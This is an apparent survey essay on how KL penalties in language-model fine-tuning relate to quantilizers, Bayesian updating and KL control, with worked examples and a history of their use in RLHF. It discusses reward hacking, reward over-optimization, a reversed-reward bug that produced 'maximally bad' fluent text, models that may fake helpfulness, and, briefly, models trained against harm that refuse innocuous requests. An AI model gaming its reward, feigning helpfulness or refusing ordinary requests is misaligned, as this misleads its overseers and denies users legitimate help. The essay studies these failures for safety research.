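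In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) train language models using percentiles as rewards. For each prompt, they generate answers from the reference model and score them with the reward model. A training answer's new reward is the share of these reference answers that score no higher than it does. Fine-tuning then moves each training answer's density ratio toward the value given by the exponential tilt.

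To calculate this value, they need the normalizer, the number that makes the tilt's probabilities add up to 1. It is normally out of reach for a language model because it involves a sum over every possible answer. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that estimating it reasonably well would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. But percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, so the normalizer is simply the average of exp(u/β) over that range:

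Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

The density ratio of an answer at percentile u is exp(u/β)/Z. It is highest at u = 1, where it equals

1 / (β · (1 − exp(−1/β)))

This ceiling is 10.0005 for β = 0.1 and 100 to many decimal places for β = 0.01. For small β, it is almost exactly 1/β, so β limits the density ratio just as q does in a quantilizer. The median answer, by contrast, becomes about 15 times less likely when β = 0.1.

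Matrenok and colleagues use percentiles because this lets them compute the normalizer exactly. The ceiling follows from their formula, but reading it as a safety guarantee like Taylor's is an inference that goes beyond their stated purpose. They also allow further transformations of the percentile reward, and one that stretched the top of the scale enough would remove the ceiling.

The bounded target does not seem to hurt performance. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The models had about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training minimizes the average squared error over the training answers and does not enforce the ceiling on every answer, so a rare answer that never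 comes up in training could still exceed it.

### Who makes the connection

Few people have used quantilization to justify the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues come close when they call quantilization a closely related approach, but only in one sentence of their literature review, where they cite Taylor, Carey and a 2017 paper by Everitt and co-authors. They also explain that the penalty is appealing because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy should remain very unlikely, an argument that would also apply to a quantilizer. The rest of their paper is about why this can fail when the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted behavior.

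One forum commenter states the view more directly, calling the KL penalty a more elegant version of quantilization that developers arrived at by accident when they added the penalty to keep the model's outputs coherent. The same commenter worries about training in several stages, with each stage penalizing drift only from the model that the previous stage produced. If a ratio bound lets each stage make an answer up to ten times as likely, three stages could make it up to a thousand times as likely.

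Another commenter thinks the important part of Taylor's work was her proof that a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under the conservative cost constraint, rather than the idea of keeping a policy close to a safe one, since modern RLHF already does that. The commenter adds that best-of-n and perfect KL-constrained reinforcement learning are optimal in similar senses, but that real training algorithms have trouble reaching the optimum. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies consistent with this last point, in which best-of-n achieved a better tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

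Other people share the motive behind quantilizers without using the name. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* doubts that people will ever give good feedback on complex tasks, and sees staying close to existing data as an important protection against Goodhart's law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a common hope that balancing the reward against a KL penalty will lead to good results even if the reward is partly wrong.

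The forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether ordinary progress in reinforcement learning provides this kind of safety without extra effort. Its example is a model that has learned to carry a grandmother out of a burning building through the front door. If training makes only small changes to what the model tends to do, the model should not start blowing up buildings to get people out faster. One commenter doubts that the KL term restrains long-term plans this way, and thinks it mostly keeps each sentence natural, so a model could still write beautiful paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

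Researchers who work on fine-tuning usually give more practical reasons for the penalty. Lambert writes that fine-tuning methods can move a model too far from the strong general model it started as. Matrenok et al. want to maintain fluency and diversity, and Beirami et al. want to preserve the model's capabilities. Lambert and Matrenok et al. also mention over-optimization of the reward, the concern they share with Taylor.

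People who write about quantilizers often treat them as an idea nobody has put into practice. LessWrong's page describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design and does not mention KL penalties. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considered quantilizers among ways to limit how hard a system optimizes at runtime. The company expects a significant loss of performance, because a quantilizer restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and it does not expect the method to be cost-effective. That may be right for an agent carrying out long plans. For single answers from a language model, best-of-n already provides the same ratio bound, and people use it because it improves the answers.

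## The view that KL-regularized fine-tuning is Bayesian inference

A quantilizer stays close to its base distribution because unfamiliar actions may do harm. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a different reason for keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its reference model in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior, a starting estimate of how probable each text is, and the reward as evidence. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty then updates the prior on the evidence.

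### Distribution collapse

If training maximizes only the proxy reward, and one answer scores higher than all the others, the best policy gives that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

The forum version of their paper uses an example from a 2021 paper by Khalifa and co-authors. A language model was trained with a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many texts qualified, and repeating "Paris" added no reward, but the trained model still mentioned Paris as often as possible, with very little variety.

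Every policy that always mentions Paris gets the maximum reward, including one whose sentences are as varied as the original model's sentences about Paris. But the objective doesn't favor the varied policy over the others, so which one results depends on incidental details of training.

When one answer scores highest, neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent collapse, because the collapsed policy is the true optimum. Korbak and colleagues would not want a model to produce only one text even if that text were the best. They concede that people may want only the single best output for a translation or a summary, but they still see value in a full distribution there, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's most probable output is often poor.

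### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the posterior. The exponential tilt has the same form, with the reference probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

To make exp(r/β) a real likelihood, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes/no "optimality variable", O. They set β to 1 and assume that rewards are never above zero, so that exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1, and they define exp(r(x)) as the probability that O = 1 given the text x. For example, if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

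Here is a small case with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Probability that it is acceptable | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

For β = 1, multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02. These add up to 0.62, the chance that a random answer from the reference model is acceptable, and dividing each of them by 0.62 gives the posterior. Lowering β amounts to counting the same evidence more times. For example, setting β = 0.5 squares every likelihood, as if two independent raters had both accepted the answer.

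### Deriving the penalty

No network can represent the posterior of a real language model exactly. Variational inference is a standard way around this problem, in which one looks for the closest distribution among those that one can represent. The derivation starts from the probability that a text from the reference model has O = 1, again with β = 1:

ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ ref(x) · exp(r(x))

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x), the policy's probability for that text, changes nothing:

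ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ P(x) · [ ref(x) · exp(r(x)) / P(x) ]

The sum is now an average over the policy's own texts. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

ln p(O = 1) ≥ Σ P(x) · ln[ ref(x) · exp(r(x)) / P(x) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the right-hand side equals

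E[r] − KL(P ‖ ref)

This is the objective of KL-regularized fine-tuning. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. The left-hand side does not depend on the policy, so training raises the bound toward a fixed value. The remaining gap is KL(P ‖ posterior), which is zero only when the policy equals the posterior. Maximizing reward minus the penalty is therefore the same as minimizing this divergence. Dividing the rewards by β at the start extends the argument to other values of β.

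In the case with three answers, the objective's maximum is ln 0.62, or −0.48. The untrained reference model scores −0.72. A policy that has collapsed to always giving answer A has a higher average reward, −0.11, but it also incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, or 0.69. Its total is −0.80, which is worse than the reference model's score.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of their view is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution that describes how the model should behave. Inference means building something that samples from that distribution, at least approximately. Either can fail on its own, since the target may misrepresent what people want, and the trained network may approximate the target poorly.

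The exponential tilt is only one possible target. If a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. (The paper's formula for this case swaps the 1 and 0, so as written it would keep only the texts with curses.) The forum version also suggests using the reward model's uncertainty, so that more uncertain scores change the probabilities less.

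KL-regularized fine-tuning does the second job, approximating the target, by adjusting the network's weights. Decoding-time methods instead change how a program generates text from those weights. The simplest is filtering, which discards unacceptable texts and samples again. On the Bayesian view, both are ways to approximate a posterior, and a developer could try out a target by filtering before training on it. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his forum comments, calls the choice of target the more neglected job. He says that people rarely write the target down, whereas methods for approximating a distribution will improve anyway.

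Generative Distributional Control (GDC), a method from Khalifa and co-authors, also trains a network to match a target, but it minimizes KL(target ‖ policy) instead of KL(policy ‖ target). Its objective therefore averages over the target's texts instead of the policy's, and no longer amounts to maximizing an expected reward. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC achieves results comparable to reinforcement learning without being a form of it. They argue that the divergence must account for the success, because reinforcement learning leads to collapse without a divergence term, while minimizing a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. This is a good argument about fluency and variety, but the reward still matters, because GDC's target also has to encode what people prefer.

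The two orders have the same best policy if the network can represent the target, but they penalize different mistakes. Suppose the target is split evenly between two kinds of answer, and the policy gives only one kind, with the right relative probabilities within that kind. KL(policy ‖ target) is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(target ‖ policy) is infinite. The RLHF objective therefore penalizes this loss of variety much less than GDC's does.

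### A quantilizer as exact conditioning

Quantilization is Bayesian updating on a yes/no observation. Conditioning a distribution on an event means keeping the outcomes in which the event happens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. A quantilizer does this to the base distribution, and the event is that the proxy reward is in the top fraction q. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the event has to include a weighted coin toss for that action.) The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the base distribution.

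A KL penalty with a yes/no reward gives a softer version of conditioning. If answers in the top tenth get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a top answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers in the top tenth | Density ratio of top answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
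| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 9.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 9.996 | 2.30 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | – | 100% | 10 | 2.30 |

When the reward is yes or no, the policy approaches the quantilizer as β approaches zero. In the Paris example, even a tiny penalty would in theory single out the reference model's own distribution of texts about Paris. At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and every policy that gives only top answers is equally good, including collapsed ones. With ordinary graded scores, lowering β moves the policy towards a maximizer instead.

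The link to conditioning also gives the posterior a ratio bound, since conditioning on an event with probability Z under the reference model can make an answer at most 1/Z times as likely. In the three-answer case, Z is 0.62, so no answer can become more than about 1.6 times as likely. Korbak and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The bound offers much less protection than Taylor's because a designer chooses q directly, whereas Z depends on the rewards and β and may be extremely small. The bound also requires rewards to have a maximum.

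### Is staying close a hack?

The forum version states that KL penalties are not a hack. One commenter thought that staying close to the original distribution was more of a hack than the post suggested. In this commenter's view, a model should usually give the output that looks best, without randomness. A designer who wants ten different answers should reward variety, for example by asking for a solution assuming all previous attempts failed. The commenter considered resemblance to web text at best a shortcut to that variety, and valued the penalty mainly for maintaining exploration and slowing change during training.

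Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences and need only a small adjustment. The reward model would then need to be reliable only on text that resembles web text, which is easier than being reliable on arbitrary strings. He added that a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly.

The commenter who thinks staying close to existing data protects against Goodhart's law thought it very important that RLHF produce an actual conditional of the original model. Staying close to real data is a principled choice if the goal is a system that predicts the world well.

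The two sides partly have different systems in mind. A reader asked what happens when a model queries a search engine or talks with a person during training, so that its output affects what it sees next. Korbak answered that for a system meant to make decisions, training on language may be only a step toward that goal, and closeness to the original distribution may matter only as a means to it, but that closeness could be valuable in itself for a conversational store of knowledge. So the Bayesian reading is more persuasive for a model that answers questions than for one that acts.

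### Conditioning predictive models

*Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, develops the second side's position. It is part of the series *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which proposes using language models purely as predictors and getting useful work from them by choosing what they predict. The essay defines the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned on some observation rather than, say, an agent. If Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty is an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

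A designer would still not know which condition training had imposed. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the camera frame corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there, but a reward for helpfulness could correspond to conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the same scores. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the optimality-variable derivation. If that isn't possible, a bounded reward at least limits the size of the update.

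They also mention evidence that real training departs from the Bayesian limit. Fine-tuned models often settle on one high-reward way of answering and ignore others that may be equally good, whereas an exact posterior would keep the reference model's variety among equally good answers. For instance, a model trained to avoid harm might refuse even innocuous requests. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, since pretraining penalizes a model for missing what people write, while RLHF penalizes it for writing what people would reject. They suspect that some collapse might even be good for safety, because pretrained models often produce text that no human would write.

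A reader of the essay suggests that the penalties used in practice are too weak for ordinary Bayesian updating, and that training may resemble updating on a dataset with 50 copies of each example. In the three-answer case, 50 copies correspond to β = 0.02, which gives answer A a posterior probability of almost exactly 1. So with a weak penalty, even an exact posterior can look collapsed when the answers' scores differ.

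Decision transformers are another way to condition on reward. They learn to predict the reward before producing the output, so a user can request an output with a chosen reward. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to quantilization, because the user can ask for a good result rather than the most extreme one. They warn that requesting a reward far above any in the training data could be more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning.

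Korbak's later work on pretraining with human preferences comes even closer to a quantilizer. He describes marking roughly the safest 5% of training sentences as good and the rest as bad, so that the model can generate text under the "good" label. If the model learned the labels perfectly, each sentence it generated under that label would come from a quantilizer with q = 0.05 and the training text as its base distribution.

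### Whether filtering is safer than a KL penalty

A more practical question is whether RLHF exploits a flawed reward more than filtering does. In the comments on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, davidad argued that it does. Human raters may prefer an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". Impressive reasoning tends to go with accuracy in ordinary text and in the text that filtering selects from, but fine-tuning can change the model so that this is no longer true of its output.

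Buck answered that under a KL penalty the best policy only reweights the original distribution, and he saw no general reason for this to be worse than best-of-n. Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then constructed a case without a KL penalty in which fine-tuning is worse. Their model mixes three components: one makes answers both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. Fine-tuning can change the weights of the mixture but not the components.

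For example, if the components have equal weights, average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, and equal random variation, the model averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Filtering for answers with a persuasiveness of 2 raises average truth to 1.17. Fine-tuning for persuasiveness reaches an average of 2 by putting all the weight on the component that is only persuasive, which lowers average truth to 0.

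Paul Christiano replied that the model in this example cannot produce the filtered distribution because its weights must add up to 1. He wrote that, with a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch can only come from such a limit on capability. Marks thought the important limit was which distributions a network can represent, and he doubted that real networks could approximate an exponential tilt very well. Under the split that Korbak and colleagues propose, the problem here is the approximation rather than the target.

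An example from the commenter LawrenceC shows how the target distribution itself can fail. It has a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Sampling only from sentences with rewards above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. To match that risk, an exponential tilt would need a β of about 22,000, which would raise the average reward of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.04. If rewards were capped at 100, a tilt with β = 1 would raise that average to about 99 at the same risk. This supports the advice to use bounded rewards.

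Erik Jenner pointed out that filtering can also break the link between a score and what it stands for, if the selection is strong enough. Buck concluded that one cannot know which method does worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how the overseer's score and the true utility vary together.

LawrenceC also mentioned Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal under the conservative cost constraint, and added that a KL-regularized policy is optimal in a similar sense if the worst case is taken only over reward functions close enough to the proxy. This is a kind of guarantee, but it comes from worst-case reasoning rather than Bayes' rule.

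### What the Bayesian reading leaves open

The Bayesian reading explains well why a KL penalty preserves fluency and variety, and why filtering and fine-tuning can serve the same purpose. Korbak and colleagues never claim that the penalty limits harm. If the reward model is wrong, the posterior is still a correct update, but on bad evidence. Kwa and colleagues show that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are relatively common, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the reference model.

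Korbak and colleagues admit that they take the reward model as given, although a policy can exploit the reward model's errors and the people who rank outputs may not represent the wider population. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed only 68% to 72% of the time, so there may be no single correct reward. Their account also gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as β.

Another admitted gap concerns Bai et al.'s (2022) finding that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The exponential tilt may explain part of this. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the average by σ · √(2 · KL), which is also proportional to √KL. But that formula compares the best policies for different values of β, while Bai et al. tracked policies during training.

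*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests whether the prior is needed. It studies training that uses no reference model and rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. This is equivalent to using a prior under which gibberish is as probable as a sensible sentence of the same length. The method performs poorly when the model trains on outputs it generates during training, as expected if the reference model contributes information. Yet SimPO, another method without a reference model, succeeds when training on a fixed set of preference data, perhaps because that data already consists of ordinary text.

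Lambert shows a reinforcement learning run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β = 0 and a reward that a program can verify. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this a healthy run, though it may have reduced the variety of the model's outputs, which a KL curve doesn't measure. The collapse that Korbak and colleagues derive is a property of the optimum, and training can improve a model a great deal without reaching that optimum.

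## The view that the KL penalty is a training device with its own history

Researchers had been fine-tuning sequence models with a KL penalty for about six years when Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for it was "not widely understood". But the people who developed the penalty had explained that they wanted fluent, varied output and stable training, and that they had only limited trust in their rewards. On this view, the penalty is a practical training device that came from control theory, and its justification doesn't depend on quantilizers or Bayes' rule.

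### KL control

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, through a series of decisions. Emanuel Todorov published a paper on linearly solvable decision problems in 2007, and Kappen, Gómez and Opper published one in 2012 that treats control as a form of inference. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) cites both as sources for KL control, in which an agent maximizes its reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy.

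The KL penalty also simplifies the mathematics of planning. An ordinary reward maximizer works out the value of a situation by finding the best action there, then the best action after that, and so on. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the equations in *Sequence Tutor* reduce to

exp V(s) = Σ prior(a) · exp(r(a)) · exp V(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, and s′ is the situation that action a leads to. A weighted sum replaces the search for a maximum. The equation is also linear in exp V, which is the reason for Todorov's term.

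Suppose a melody needs one last note. The prior policy plays note A with probability 0.9 and note B with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 2 for B. Then exp V is 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64, so V is about 0.49. The KL controller plays B 45% of the time, while a maximizer would always play B, for a value of 2.

### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

Jaques and colleagues first trained a neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies were dull, and 63% of the notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note too often. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of melodic composition and penalize it for drifting from the original network. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners clearly preferred the new melodies. When they trained another network on the rules alone, the original network assigned that network's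 notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what random choices among the 38 possible actions would get.

*Sequence Tutor* uses the penalty to preserve variety and what the network had learned from real songs. It also warns that people often cannot fully trust hand-written rewards, which is close to Taylor's reason for quantilizing. But it does not fully trust the data either, because data can contain biases, and the repeated notes were a fault of the original network that the reward had to correct. Taylor's proposal treats the base distribution as the safe part, whereas in *Sequence Tutor* the reward and the data each make up for faults in the other.

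A second experiment, on drug-like molecules, shows a limit of this approach. The network wrote molecules as strings of letters, and the reward was higher for valid molecules that would be easy to make and suitable as drugs. The model could exploit an early version of the reward by writing the single letter N or a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for such strings. The final model still tended to produce simple, carbon-rich molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network. Its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Neither a KL penalty nor a quantilizer does much to discourage a shortcut that is already probable under the reference model.

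The next application was dialogue. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a fixed record of 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. The bots learned to estimate the future reward of each possible next word. These estimates are noisy for words with little data, so choosing the word with the highest estimate favours words whose value is overestimated. Trying those words would correct the overestimates, but these bots could not experiment during training. The KL penalty kept them near language for which they had data.

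The reward included points for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation. Without the KL penalty, a bot asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the maximum of 30 tokens. With it, the bots became polite and cheerful. People rated each bot on five qualities, for up to seven points each. The average total was 14.0 to 14.7 for bots with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for the others.

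A method resembling best-of-n got the lowest total. It draws several candidates for the next word from the original model and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. This result is weak evidence against quantilizers, because Jaques and colleagues explain that the network making the estimates had drifted far from realistic language. The penalized bots did no better than the original model on quality ratings, although they drew more positive reactions from users. Carey's quantilizers mostly did not beat plain imitation either.

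### How OpenAI adopted the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty to large pretrained language models, using reward models trained on human judgments. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts. They credit both papers by Jaques and co-authors for the KL constraint.

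"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It rewards variety, as an entropy bonus would, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the story tasks it also helps define the task, because the human raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The second purpose closely resembles Taylor's January 2016 derivation. Ziegler and colleagues first trained the reward model on answers sampled from the original language model, so its average error should be smallest on such answers. Taylor had also assumed a small average error there, but Ziegler and colleagues offered no proof like hers.

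Their other remedy was to collect new human judgments as the policy changed and retrain the reward model on them. This helped with summarization but made little difference for style. Retraining extends the range where the reward model is reliable, so the policy can safely move further from its starting point. A quantilizer's designer has no equivalent option, because better scores do not make unfamiliar actions safer under Taylor's cost constraint.

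In some runs the software adjusted β by up to 2% at a time to keep the KL divergence near a target, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have a q of about 1 in 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues introduced these targets because runs with the same β could end with quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare.

A programming error by Ziegler and colleagues showed what the penalty does when the reward is badly wrong. The error reversed the reward, while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. The instructions told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish without the penalty, but this output was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad". They noticed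 the problem only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to train larger models to summarize Reddit posts. They say it encourages exploration, prevents collapse onto a single kind of output, and stops the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues give one reason for using it in InstructGPT, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

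| Work | Output | Stated reasons for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | Melodies and molecules | Keep what the network learned from data; variety; imperfect rewards |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Chat replies | Avoid overestimated rewards and instability; realistic language; variety |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stories and summaries | Variety; stay where the reward model is valid; coherence and topicality |
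| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Exploration and variety; stay near what the reward model has seen |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to instructions | Limit over-optimization of the reward model |

All five share Taylor's distrust of the reward in some form, but none of the stated reasons is to limit expected harm. By 2022 the penalty was also no longer the only thing preserving the model's earlier skills. Lambert says the InstructGPT team added a separate term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text, because its performance on standard language tests had dropped. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives only one reason for the penalty, which is that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

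### What the citations show

Jaques and co-authors (in both papers), Ziegler and colleagues, and Korbak and colleagues do not cite Taylor's quantilizer paper. Korbak and colleagues also do not mention quantilizers in their text. They trace the objective to Jaques and co-authors, and their derivation to control as inference.

The history of the KL penalty can be traced fairly clearly without Taylor. Jaques and co-authors took KL control from Todorov, Kappen and others, and OpenAI took it from them. In their summarization paper, Stiennon and colleagues credit an earlier dialogue paper for the penalty. Several of them had worked on the 2019 OpenAI paper, including Paul Christiano, who is also an author of the InstructGPT paper.

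Ziegler and colleagues don't cite Taylor's proposal, but some of them may well have known it, since they cite a good deal of other work on AI safety. Still, KL control is eight years older than Taylor's first post on quantilizers, and there is no written evidence that the penalty came from her. The two groups seem to have independently reached the idea of distrusting a proxy reward far from familiar behaviour. Taylor expressed this idea as a ratio bound and a proof about harm, and the others made it a term in a training objective.

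The objective was already in use when the Bayesian interpretation of it appeared. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the exponential tilt in 2019 and used it as a benchmark for their training. They found that a policy trained on two million continuations still earned noticeably less reward than the tilt at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Jaques and co-authors with the penalty and Korbak and colleagues with the Bayesian interpretation.

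Still, the Bayesian reading appeared earlier in this literature than the quantilizer reading did. *Sequence Tutor* already calls the original network a prior policy, and Kappen and his co-authors had described control as inference a decade before Korbak's paper. The description of the penalty as a soft quantilizer has no such precedents. It may nonetheless be a good description, since whether the penalty limits harm depends on the mathematics and the reference model, not on citation history.

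### The case for a temporary aid

Some people think the KL penalty is useful only during training. The forum commenter who called staying close to web text a hack wanted the penalty mainly to keep the policy exploring and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter in the same discussion called the penalty an optimization hack.

Exploration matters because a policy learns by comparing the answers it samples. If it gives the same answer every time, it has nothing to compare and may never find a better one. Slow change matters when people keep supplying new judgments, as in some of the runs by Ziegler and colleagues. A policy that changes too quickly can start producing answers that the reward model scores wrongly before anyone has rated answers of that kind.

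If these are the only reasons for the penalty, a developer could weaken it as the reward model improved and remove it at the end. The finished policy could then be very far from the reference model, provided the rewards had been accurate throughout training. Taylor's bound does not allow this, because it compares the finished policy with the base distribution regardless of how the policy was reached. The purely instrumental view also leaves out the third purpose that Ziegler and colleagues gave. In their story tasks, removing the penalty would have removed the only part of the objective that encouraged coherent text.

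### A limit on each step, or a fixed reference

Jacob Hilton went further in the same discussion. He expected that almost any reasonable way of limiting how much training changes the policy can work, as long as the change is small. He wrote that developers can drop the KL term from the reward if they use a well-tuned version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in all three OpenAI papers.

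In each round of PPO, the current policy writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better ones more likely. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the policy wrote the batch, the algorithm typically stops pushing it further. The next round measures the 20% from the updated policy. PPO therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move from the starting policy over many rounds.

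Jaques and colleagues draw the same distinction between their method and an earlier one called Ψ-learning. In its original form, Ψ-learning penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy, and it still solves the original problem of maximizing reward. Under the exponential tilt, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t · r/β). The result is the same as applying a single penalty towards the starting policy with coefficient β/t, which shrinks as t grows.

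Take a model with two possible answers. The reference model gives the second answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the first. With β = 1, and assuming that each round reaches the best policy for its penalty, the second answer's probability changes as follows:

| Rounds | Penalty towards the fixed reference model | Penalty towards the previous policy |
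|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 0.27% | 99.9998% |

Without a KL penalty, a model trained by Ziegler and colleagues drifted so far that it answered a story opening with phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus also produced gibberish, so the reference model did more than preserve variety. Hilton's claim may still be right, since it concerned well-tuned PPO and small changes to the policy, and nobody had tuned these runs to work without a penalty. Lambert describes later work by Shenfeld and co-authors that gives the claim some support. They found that among the policies that do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model.

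But a short, gentle training run provides little of the guarantee Taylor wanted. If a strict rule let no answer become more than 20% more likely in each round, ten rounds would give a ratio bound of about 6.2, similar to a quantilizer with q = 0.16. After 55 rounds the bound would be above 22,000, and the story-continuation runs by Ziegler and colleagues used about 2,000 batches. PPO does not enforce even this rule, because its limit applies to single tokens and removes the incentive to exceed it without preventing that.

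## Whether limiting average divergence limits rare disasters

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model keeps the final policy near its starting point, while PPO's limit on each training step does not. But the penalty applies only to the average divergence, and Taylor was worried about disasters caused by single actions that people almost never take.

### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose the reference model gives one disastrous answer with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives that answer at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and other policies with the same divergence can make the disaster far more likely.

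The cheapest way, in nats, to raise the disaster's probability from p to s is to shrink the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. The density ratio then has only two values, s/p for the disaster and (1 − s)/(1 − p) for everything else, so

KL = s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If p is one in a million and s is 0.203, the first term is 0.203 × 12.22 = 2.48 and the second is −0.18, so their sum is 2.30. This policy causes the disaster about one time in five, which is about 20,000 times the quantilizer's maximum rate.

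If the disaster is rarer to begin with, the quantilizer's ceiling falls in proportion, but the worst case under the KL limit hardly improves:

| Probability under the reference model | Ceiling for the quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Highest probability at a KL divergence of 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |
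| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% |

Rarity enters the formula only through a logarithm, and the logarithm merely doubles between one in a million and one in a trillion.

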